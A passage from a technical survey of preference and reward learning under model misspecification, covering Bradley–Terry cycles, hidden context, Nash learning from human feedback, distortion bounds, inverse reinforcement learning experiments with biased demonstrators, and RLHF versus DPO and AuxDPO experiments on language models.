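The guarantee about class error is weak in practice. For inputs described by 1,000 numbers, doubling the network's depth and width lowers that part of the bound by only about 0.6%, even under the theorem's strongest smoothness assumption. The theorem therefore shows that making the network larger can eventually remove class error, but not that any existing network is large enough.

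A reward function can rank responses correctly even when the triangle-curl is positive, as the fit in the example does for all three pairs. A cycle is worse because any ranking contradicts the majority on at least one pair. Suppose 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each two-thirds of the time. The log-odds are each ln 2, the curl is 3 ln 2, or 2.08, and the triangle-curl is 0.96. With equal counts for each pair, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

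Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from real data to future work. It would require reliable preference probabilities for three responses to the same prompt, and most data sets have only one label per pair.

### What fitting recovers

Pukdee and colleagues start from the recorded data, a list of winners and losers. For each pair, they divide how often y beats y′ by how often y′ beats y. They prove that the data have a Bradley–Terry form if and only if some positive function h makes this ratio equal to h(y)/h(y′) for every pair that people compared. The reward is then the logarithm of h.

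One way to satisfy this condition is to draw winners and losers independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The reward is then ln[p₊(y)/p₋(y)]. For example, a developer might label a strong model's answers as winners and a weak model's answers as losers. If the strong model gives a certain answer 60% of the time and the weak model gives it 20% of the time, that answer's reward is ln 3. Bradley–Terry fits such data perfectly even if the strong model differs mainly in using more bullet points, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the reward measures quality.

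Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no reward function fits the preferences, maximum likelihood finds the pseudo-true parameter, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove that if both responses in each pair come from the same distribution, every response's average win rate under the best fit equals its true average win rate. In the first example, response 1 wins 73% of its comparisons, and its predicted win rates of 66% and 80% also average 73%. The fit can still mispredict how often a response beats a particular opponent.

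The comparison counts can therefore decide which response in a cycle gets the highest reward. Suppose people compare response 1 with 2 and response 2 with 3 ten times as often as they compare 3 with 1. The fitted rewards are about 1.03, 0.52 and 0, so the model predicts that 1 beats 3 in 74% of comparisons, although 1 actually loses two-thirds of them. With equal reference probabilities and a penalty weight of 0.1, RLHF then gives response 1 a probability of more than 99%. If the rare comparison were 1 with 2 instead, response 2 would get the highest reward.

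### Pooling people who each have a reward

A data set can contain a preference cycle even if no individual's preferences are cyclic. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people. From best to worst, the first ranks the options 1, 2, 3, the second ranks them 2, 3, 1 and the third ranks them 3, 1, 2. A reward function can fit each person's ranking. But two of the three people prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3 and two prefer 3 to 1, so the majority preferences form the cycle above. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in the eighteenth century.

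Pooling judges can violate Bradley–Terry even when they all agree about the rewards. Suppose the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 for every judge, but half have β = 1 and half have β = 3. The pooled log-odds are 1.67 for each adjacent pair and 2.74 for the outer pair, so the curl is 0.61. The curl is nonzero because pooling averages probabilities, and the log-odds of an average probability generally differ from the average of the log-odds.

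Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning* for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, mood or criterion. They prove that if people compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This follows because the fit's predicted average win rates match the observed ones, and a response with a higher reward has a higher predicted average win rate.

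They construct a case with three groups of people and three responses:

| Response | Utility for 60% of people | Utility for 30% | Utility for 10% | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

Response A beats both B and C 60% of the time and has by far the highest average utility. But B has the highest win rate because it beats C 90% of the time, so its fitted reward is about 0.15 higher than A's. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, for an average utility of 3.6. With a penalty weight of 0.1, RLHF raises B's probability to 81% and lowers A's to 19%. This reduces average utility to 3.4, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted reward class.

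Judges can also gain by lying. If the 60% whose favorite is A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 35% and A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted reward still ranks responses by average utility if hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response and a mild further condition holds. Hidden context can distort the ranking when some responses divide people more than others.

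A better estimator can't always recover average utility, because populations with different averages can produce the same comparisons. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. If everyone reports their true preference, A and B win equally often in both populations. Average utility is not identifiable from these comparisons, even with only two types of people in each population.

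### Richer features and disagreement

A reward model scores features of a response, so it gives two responses with the same features the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the excess loss exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that have the same features but that people judge differently. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no reward function can fit, even after those preferences are averaged over responses with the same features.

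The two-thirds cycle illustrates the split between embedding loss and agreement cost. If the only feature has the same value for responses 1 and 3, the model has to treat them alike. Averaging over the two makes every comparison 50%, which a constant reward fits perfectly, so the whole excess loss of 0.057 per comparison is embedding loss. Adding a second feature that separates 1 from 3 removes the embedding loss, but no reward function fits the cycle itself. The best reward is still constant and the excess loss is still 0.057, but all of it is now agreement cost.

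Dong and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff in which the best level of detail may lie between the extremes, and they report that total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level in their experiments. However, if each new set of features keeps the old ones, every earlier reward remains available, so the best possible total loss cannot rise. Total loss can still rise if the fit is imperfect, or because of the bounds their theorem places on rewards at each level. The split is more useful as a diagnosis, since better features can reduce the embedding loss, but reducing the agreement cost requires a different kind of model or different data.

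Their main lower bound counts only majority cycles, so it misses the loss of agreement when three responses have a consistent order and the higher-ranked response in each pair is preferred 73% of the time. An intermediate version of their bound uses the same sum of log-odds as Wills and colleagues and detects this loss.

### The loss from serving everyone with one policy

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much people can lose on average. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows her own Bradley–Terry model with parameter β. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers with unlimited data.

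Some distortion is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. With β = 4.6, a person makes a mistake 1% of the time when one option is worth 1 and the other 0. Suppose 19% of people value option A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every comparison then splits about evenly, so no method can pick out A, even though its average utility is 0.19 and every other option's is 0.08. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but their choice probabilities can't fully reflect this because they can't exceed 100%.

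For any method, the worst case is at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.34 when β = 4.6. Without a limit on how far the policy may move, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this expression, or 5.5. For large β it is at least about β, twice the unavoidable amount.

Limiting the distance from the reference policy makes RLHF's worst case much worse, because its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose 96% of people value option A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, and the other 4% value only B, at 1. Because of that minority, B beats C in 4.9% of comparisons, while A beats C in 4.6%. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the fitted reward therefore ranks B just above A, although A beats B in 70% of their comparisons. If the reference policy almost never produces C, a tight KL limit effectively restricts the policy to A and B. RLHF then puts nearly all the probability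 on B, which gives an average utility of 0.04, whereas A would give 0.21.

If the compared pairs can come from any distribution, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed β. As in the examples where DPO fails, this harm depends on people comparing responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy.

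### Modelling preferences directly

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences, including cycles. With enough capacity and data, its predictions do not depend on how often people compared each pair.

A preference model gives no single score to maximise, so their method, Nash learning from human feedback, treats the choice of policy as a game. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. The method looks for the policy π that maximises

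min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

so that no other policy beats it more than half the time. This policy is a Nash equilibrium when both players use it. In the two-thirds cycle, it gives each response a probability of one third. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, it always chooses A, because A beats both alternatives. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1 in the game and equal reference probabilities, A gets about 63% and the average utility is 4.8, compared with 3.4 for RLHF.

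Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, whatever the reference policy, the KL limit or how the pairs are chosen. The proof relies on the Nash policy winning at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. A policy with far lower average utility could not win that often against the highest-utility policy. This is a strong argument for Nash learning, although the guarantee concerns the worst case and assumes that the policy can take any form for each prompt.

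The method has to solve a game, which is harder than maximising a score, and training needs responses from a second policy for comparison. A KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty makes the payoff strictly concave in one player's policy and strictly convex in the other's. Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps their algorithm's policy is within a KL divergence of 8/(τ²(T + 1)) of this equilibrium, where τ is the penalty weight. With τ = 0.1, the bound falls below 0.01 only after about 80,000 steps. The proof also assumes exact updates to the probability of every response, which the version for language models has to approximate.

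The preference model also has more to learn, because it cannot infer the result of one comparison from two others, as a Bradley–Terry model does. When Bradley–Terry is true, that inference is valid and reduces the data needed. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that, with limited data or capacity, the preference model may still depend on which pairs people compared.

A policy can also win more comparisons while earning less reward. Munos and colleagues give an example that fits Bradley–Terry perfectly, with three responses whose rewards are 0, 2.20 and 0.69. If the policy class forces the first response to be exactly twice as likely as the second, a mixture of those two earns the highest expected reward, 0.73. Always giving the third response earns only 0.69 but beats the mixture 50.5% of the time, so Nash learning selects it, whereas a developer who trusts the reward scale would choose the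 mixture.

Nash learning also does not recover how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. These users would rather see other content than information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. If 80% of users prefer the response without this information, both RLHF and Nash learning favour it, even if the other 20% have a much stronger preference for the response that includes it.

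A richer model of the population can remove the misspecification but still leave a problem of identifiability. Fang and colleagues describe mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, in which each hidden group has its own rewards. Such a mixture can fit pooled data that no single reward function fits, but Gölz and colleagues' example shows that very different populations can produce the same comparisons.

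Recording who made each comparison could help with both problems. If each person follows Bradley–Terry and compares the same responses many times, her data identify her own rewards up to a constant. A developer who assumes the same β for everyone could then average the differences in reward across people. But choices cannot separate β from the strength of a preference, so the average still depends on that assumption about how people's scales compare.

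## Experiments with simulated and human demonstrators

The theorems on model error concern worst cases. Experiments can measure its effects in more ordinary cases by giving behaviour that comes from a known reward to a learner with a wrong model.

### Increasing a bias gradually

Hong and colleagues tested their bound in this way. In their first task, an agent crosses a small grid that contains a distant goal, a nearer waypoint and patches of lava that trap the agent. The goal is worth 3 and the waypoint is worth 1. The learner knows everything except the value of the goal, which may be anything from 1 to 4. Moves go in the wrong direction 30% of the time.

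Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, so they took dangerous routes to the goal. Others discounted the future too heavily and tended to settle for the waypoint. The learner assumed the demonstrators had neither bias.

A simplified calculation that ignores stray moves shows how this can mislead the learner. Suppose a waypoint worth 1 is 2 steps away and the goal is 10 steps away. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98, which makes the goal the better choice if it is worth more than about 1.18. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.85 prefers the waypoint even when the goal is worth 3. The learner sees her stop at the waypoint and infers that the goal is worth less than 1.18.

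Hong and colleagues increased each bias gradually from zero. The error in the inferred reward rose with the KL divergence between the demonstrator's behaviour and the learner's model, and was small when the divergence was small. The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. The learner inferred the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations of a demonstrator that misjudged its engines or had not finished training.

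These results support the optimistic theorem, but the learner inferred only one number in each task, so two unknown rewards could not offset each other as they did in the stopover example.

### When the standard model is far from the truth

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied larger errors and more unknowns. They started from the Bellman update, the standard rule for planning, which sets the value of a state to the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. They changed one part of the rule at a time to produce eight kinds of irrational demonstrator, including one that plans only a few steps ahead and one that overestimates the chance of good outcomes.

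The demonstrators acted in 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions. The learner computed an exact posterior over 64 possible rewards, and Chan and colleagues scored the learner by its log-loss on the true reward. A learner that ignored the behaviour and treated all 64 rewards as equally likely would score ln 64, or about 4.16.

When the learner had the correct model of each demonstrator, its score varied somewhat with the kind of irrationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality lowered the score far more, and the learner could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. In a gridworld example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward because a larger one lies beyond her horizon. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

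A learner that gives the true reward a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9, even if the reward it favours would lead to nearly the same policy. The experiment therefore shows that the standard model can produce confident errors about the reward, but it doesn't measure how much those errors would worsen a robot's behaviour.

Irrational behaviour can even be more informative than rational behaviour if the learner models it correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver who wanted to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the cars whatever the weight was. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead overtook by going off the road if their weight on speed was high enough.

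| Driver's planning horizon | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25%, the same as guessing |

In the random environments, seven of the eight irrationalities led to better inference than full rationality when each was set to its best strength, but many other strengths made inference worse.

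A roughly correct model was often good enough. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that mistook a short planning horizon for heavy discounting. This fits the results of Hong and colleagues. Errors shrink as the model approaches the truth, but the standard model can be far from it.

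### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices its flashy packaging and misses the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

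Freedman and colleagues simulated a person crossing a 20 × 20 grid. The true reward combined a weight on lava, a cost for each step and 2 points for reaching the goal, and the robot had to infer the first two. The person demonstrated the best path available to her, but the robot assumed that she had chosen from a different set of paths. Regret was the true reward that the robot lost by planning with its mistaken belief instead of the belief it would have formed with the correct set. Negative regret means that the robot earned more true reward because of the mistake.

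The table shows the average over 24 cases of each type. "Best path" means the best one in either the person's set or the robot's.

| Could the person choose the best path? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options she didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

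The regrets in the first two rows are equal in size and opposite in sign. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the true set and the assumed set reverses the sign of the regret. The regret from this kind of error therefore averages to zero over the two directions.

A small example shows why the last row is so much worse. Suppose a person can take a path worth 2 or a path worth 1, and she takes the better one. If the robot thinks she could also have taken a path worth 5, it correctly infers that she prefers the path worth 2 to the one worth 1, but wrongly infers that she also prefers it to the one worth 5. If the robot also leaves out the path worth 1, it makes only the wrong inference, and its belief moves directly away from the truth.

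Median regret was zero for every type of error, so the robot usually behaved just as well with the wrong set. The averages depend on rare bad cases. The largest regret in the last row, 24.7, accounts for half of that row's average.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large assumed set, because the severe failure happens only when the robot leaves out some of the person's real options. This seems sensible, but it doesn't protect the shopper, whose robot errs by including a packet she never noticed. It also didn't help in another of their experiments, where the person considered only paths that end at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The robot concluded that the person had rejected that path, and its regret was 0.67.

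### People with an assigned goal

Chan and colleagues simulated people because any method of inferring a real person's reward depends on assumptions about how behaviour or reports reflect what people want. Studies with human participants usually avoid this problem by assigning them a goal. Such studies can show how real habits and mistakes mislead a learner, but not whether the learner's reward class includes what people care about in their own lives.

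Hong and colleagues collected Lunar Lander games from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner started with a model of near-optimal play, and the researchers mixed in more and more of the imitated human policy. The error in the inferred pad position fell as the human policy's share rose.

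Some of this improvement was inevitable, because the mixture ends at the same policy that generated the data. The steady fall in error is more informative, since it gave no sign that a nearly correct model could produce a terrible estimate. The experiment pools ten people into one policy, so it can't show what happens when individuals differ.

Individual differences may matter a great deal when people know that a robot is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a literal person, who just does the task, from a pedagogic person, who chooses actions that teach. Suppose a robot has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

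Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it gives a probability of one third that the grass is allowed. If it assumes she is pedagogic, it rules out that the grass is allowed. When the grass is allowed and the person is in fact literal, a robot that assumes she is pedagogic will be certain and wrong half the time.

Milli and Dragan prove that a robot does at least as well when it mistakes a teacher for a literal person as when it mistakes a literal person for a teacher. The proof assumes that each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it expects, so no robot does better with a literal person than one that expects a literal person. It also assumes that this robot does at least as well if the person teaches instead.

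They tested this on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. Participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible rewards. Each point was worth two cents. Some participants only played, while others knew that a learner would watch their moves and that they would also earn the learner's points. The robot had to guess which of the eight rewards was true.

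As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal players than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one even with teachers, though that difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot used a model that researchers had fitted to these same demonstrations.

Part of the explanation is that many of the human demonstrators were not teaching. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in this simulation, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

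A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' moves much better than either model alone, but giving it to the robot didn't improve the robot's guesses. Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts better can even lead to worse inferences. Suppose people with reward 1 give demonstration x or y, and people with reward 2 give y or z. Only y leaves the reward ambiguous, so predicting z more accurately doesn't improve inference. In their example, the better predictor makes the data four times as probable, but the worse one gives the true rewards a higher joint probability, 0.148 compared with 0.125.

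That example depends on a wrong prior, because the robot treats the rewards as equally likely although reward 2 is twice as common in the data. With the right prior, the model that predicts better would also infer the reward better. The general warning still holds for imperfect models, because their predictions may improve only on aspects of behaviour unrelated to the reward. The bound of Hong and colleagues guarantees a small inference error, under their conditions, when the model is close enough to the truth, but a particular improvement to the model can still increase that error.

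### Detecting a missing feature

So far the true reward was always among the learner's candidates. Bobu and colleagues studied a robot arm whose candidates left something out. Their method, which estimates how reliably the person follows each candidate reward, works as follows when someone guides the arm through a whole task:

1. The robot lists candidate rewards. In the experiments, these were 19 combinations of weights on the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. All have the same overall size, so that values of β are comparable between candidates.
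2. It pairs each candidate with nine values of β, from 0.01 (almost random behaviour) to 100 (almost perfect).
3. For each pair, it computes the probability of the demonstrated path relative to 1,500 alternatives, then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.
4. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every candidate, the robot treats the demonstration as unexplained. It can then ask for clarification or ignore the input.

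Suppose three paths have rewards of 0, −1 and −2 under one candidate set of weights. If the person takes the path with the highest reward, a higher β fits her choice better, since the predicted probability of that choice rises from 33% at β = 0 to 67% at β = 1. If she takes the path with the lowest reward, the probability falls from 33% to 9% over the same range, so a β near zero fits best. At β = 0 all candidates make the same prediction, so the demonstration doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the weights.

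Corrections made during a task require a faster method. When the person pushes the arm, the robot computes how the push changes the features in its model, then finds the smallest push that would have had the same effect on them. Its estimate of β is inversely proportional to the difference between the squared sizes of the two pushes. Suppose a downward push of 3 units would have been enough. A push of 3 units down and 4 sideways has size 5 and leaves a difference of 25 − 9 = 16. An almost straight push of size 3.1 leaves a difference of only 0.61, so the estimate of β is about 26 times higher.

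The robot converts this estimate into a probability that its known features explain the push, using earlier corrections for which the experimenters knew the answer. The lower this probability, the more it scales down its usual change to the weights, so a push that is almost certainly about something else hardly changes them.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who corrected a robot arm carrying a cup. The arm held the cup too high above the table in some tasks and at the wrong angle in others. The robot's reward model included the relevant feature in half the tasks. The experimenters showed each participant the desired path in advance, so they could measure how far the robot's final behaviour was from it.

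When the relevant feature was missing, the new method came significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a method with a fixed β (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. When the robot knew the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly, although a study of 12 people could miss a small disadvantage of the new method. The improvement comes entirely from not learning the wrong things, because the robot still doesn't learn to hold the cup upright.

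Demonstrations from another 12 people showed where the method fails. They were asked to keep the cup away from their bodies, a feature missing from the robot's model. Their paths fitted none of the robot's candidates, and the estimated β was low. From a different starting position, however, some paths that avoided the body also avoided the laptop. The robot then inferred with high confidence that distance from the laptop mattered, much as the learner in the earlier example attributed the value of accuracy to clarity.

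The method can also misclassify a known feature as missing. People who were asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it immediately. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy, although all 12 together pointed to the right feature. A low β means only that behaviour looks random under every candidate reward, so it can't distinguish between a missing feature, a clumsy person and a wrong Boltzmann model.

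More data can help if they are varied enough that no single wrong reward explains all of them. This becomes harder as the reward class grows, because a richer class is more likely to contain a wrong reward that fits. Bobu and colleagues suggest starting with a small class and switching to a richer one when confidence is low under every candidate reward, though they did not test this.

### Learning the bias from data

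If nobody can write down the right behavioural model, the learner could try to infer it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the demonstrator's planner, which takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. They then searched for the reward that made the network reproduce the observed behaviour.

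Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a planner from a reward, so the learner needed a further assumption. In one version, the learner was trained on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards of 1,000 others. In another, the learner was given no rewards but started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. Both versions assume that the demonstrator has the same bias in every task.

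The tasks were random 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Six demonstrators made no random mistakes. One of them was optimal, and the other five had systematic biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Another six were noisy versions of the first six. The table shows the share of the maximum true reward that an agent earned when it planned optimally with the inferred reward, averaged over each group.

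| Learner | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% | 72% |
| Network, assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns the bias from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, starts optimal and then learns the bias | 87% | 86% | 86% |
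| Network, learns everything from scratch | 3% | 3% | 3% |

When all the learners planned with a neural network, learning the demonstrator's bias worked better than assuming a fixed one. But a network only approximates exact planning. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98% of the possible reward, while the two versions that learned the bias earned 87% and 89%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning the bias.

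On average, the exact planner won easily when demonstrators made no random mistakes, even if they were biased, because a biased demonstrator often still reaches the best square. With the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, it earned only 9%. A designer who knows how noisy people are may do better with an exact planner, but one who doesn't would have done better here by learning the bias.

The last row of the table shows the identifiability problem. With an optimal demonstrator, the network that learned everything from scratch predicted 72% of actions correctly after the experimenters moved the walls, the best result of any method. The exact planner predicted only 26%, partly because several actions are often equally good. Yet the rewards inferred by the network earned 3% of the maximum, while those inferred with the exact planner earned 98%. The network had learned a planner and rewards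 that together reproduced the behaviour, but the rewards were useless to any other planner.

Better networks could reduce the approximation error but would not by themselves solve this problem. The successful versions needed either thousands of tasks with known rewards or a demonstrator close to optimal. Known rewards are easy to supply in a simulation, but real people's rewards are hard to determine, which is why Chan and colleagues used simulations.

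### Typical errors and proven worst cases

None of these studies found the failure that the worst-case theorems describe, in which an arbitrarily small error in the model causes an enormous error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues looked for it most directly and found that the error in the reward grew smoothly with the error in the model. Neither their simulated biases nor their human players resembled the contrived person in their own worst case.

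But serious failures also occurred without an adversary. In Shah and colleagues' grid experiments, assuming that a noisy demonstrator never errs lost more than 90% of the available reward. In Freedman and colleagues' experiments, mistaken beliefs about the available options occasionally led the robot to infer the opposite of the truth. These modelling errors were large, but a designer could easily make them.

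The experiments also left out some conditions that the theorems rely on. Several had only a few possible rewards, so the data were usually enough to identify one. Freedman et al. and Shah et al. scored the inferred reward in the same environment in which it was inferred, so their results do not test Skalse and Abate's theorems about changed environments.

Small experiments are also poorly suited to measuring rare disasters. If a modelling error caused a disaster in one case out of a thousand, a study of 24 cases would include no disasters about 98% of the time.

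## Experiments that train language models

The proofs about DPO and two-stage RLHF show that the better method can depend on whether the policy class or the reward class is too small. Shi and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They treated the score from an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward, so they could measure each trained policy's true reward.

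### A controlled test of the four cases

They first fine-tuned GPT-2-large on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set about the safety of chatbot responses. To make a weak policy, they froze the first half of the model's blocks (groups of layers) and trained the rest. To make a weak reward model, they trained only the last block and a new output layer. In the strong conditions, they trained every block of the policy, and RLHF used the true reward. The DPO runs used the online version, and they ran each experiment with three random seeds.

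| | Policy fully trainable | Policy half frozen |
|---|---|---|
| **RLHF uses the true reward** | RLHF gained an advantage as the rewards grew larger | RLHF won |
| **RLHF uses the weak reward model** | DPO won | DPO won |

These results agree with the theory, which predicts a tie in the upper left cell only if both methods reach their best policy. When rewards are large, the online DPO loss approximates the RLHF objective poorly, which can lead training away from the best policy.

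The upper right cell is a fairly clean test of the choice of loss. Both methods compared the policy's implicit reward with the true reward on the policy's own responses. RLHF minimised the squared error in reward differences, while DPO minimised the log-loss of the predicted preferences. A large enough policy class contains a policy that minimises both losses, so the choice between them matters only when the class lacks one. But RLHF could also gain an advantage with a fully trainable policy, so some of its lead here may come from how training proceeds.

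The lower left cell is harder to interpret because the weak reward model differed from DPO in its training data as well as in having fewer trainable parameters. DPO learned from the exact preference probabilities implied by the true reward, on fresh responses. The weak reward model learned from the data set's own labels of which response was safer, on about 9,000 fixed comparisons. A full-size reward model trained on the same labels might also have lost to DPO.

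In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a DPO model and an ordinary reward model on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, starting from the same language model. As the data became scarcer, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward. Both fitted at least 85% of their training comparisons, so a shortage of data seems a better explanation for the gap than a model class that is too small.

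### AuxDPO on larger models

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO, their version of DPO with auxiliary variables, on models with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons between chatbot responses, or on part of the benchmark used for testing. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each.

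| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.37% | 25.37% |
| DPO | 27.06% | 46.60% |
| IPO | 31.73% | 47.17% |
| DPOP | 32.64% | 48.25% |
| AuxDPO | 39.26% | 51.95% |

IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error, and DPOP adds a penalty for making preferred responses less likely. Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, including law, where it fell from 27% to 24%. AuxDPO raised accuracy in law to 35%.

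AuxDPO did not always perform best. Gopalan and colleagues also measured how often each model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, IPO improved this accuracy by 14.58% over the starting model, and AuxDPO improved it by 12.52%.

AuxDPO's gains may have causes other than correcting misspecification. The method discards its extra variables after training, so they can't directly help the model answer exam questions. During training, however, each comparison has two variables of its own, which can absorb a mistaken or unusual label that the policy would otherwise have to fit. This could improve results even if the policy class were large enough to represent the true reward.

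The null-space constraint on these variables is also a problem at this size. The largest model has 8 billion trainable parameters and UltraFeedback has only about 340,000 comparisons, so setting every variable to zero is probably the only way to satisfy the constraint exactly. The version for large models includes a term that rewards non-zero values, so its advantage probably depends on violating the constraint.

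IPO and DPOP do not enlarge the set of rewards that the policy can express, yet after training on UltraFeedback they achieved 38% and 46% of AuxDPO's gain over DPO. AuxDPO may therefore be partly correcting problems that have little to do with the policy class.

Gopalan and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an experiment that varied how much of the model they trained, with 20 seeds for each setting. If misspecification causes the problem, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters can change. They report that it did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last block or a small adapter inside it. But it often did better with every parameter trainable too, and its lead was larger when the training and test data came from different sources. Both misspecification and overfitting should make a model transfer poorly to new data. Running AuxDPO with the same number of variables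 and a randomly chosen constraint would help separate the two explanations.

It is also unclear what the exam scores measure. Before preference training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 10% in chemistry, no better than guessing, and AuxDPO raised its score to 27%. Comparisons of chatbot responses are unlikely to have taught it much chemistry. More plausibly, it became better at giving answers it could already work out.

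The other measure, ranking accuracy, can improve while a model's responses get worse. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports this for DPO on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. As training moved the policy further from the reference policy, its accuracy on held-out comparisons kept rising, but its win rate against the reference policy peaked and then fell. The learned reward and the win rate rose together over the range tested when the policy was instead trained by RLHF with GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above average. Close to the reference policy, however, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at a comparable KL divergence.

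### Is checking easier than generating?

The decline under DPO suggests that what a policy learns from fixed comparisons doesn't always carry over to the responses it generates. Training on the model's own responses often works better, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, investigated why. They trained models from the Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts, using the same human comparisons in two ways:

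- In offline DPO, they trained the policy directly on the comparisons.
- In online DPO, they first fitted a reward model to the comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and they ran DPO on the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest.

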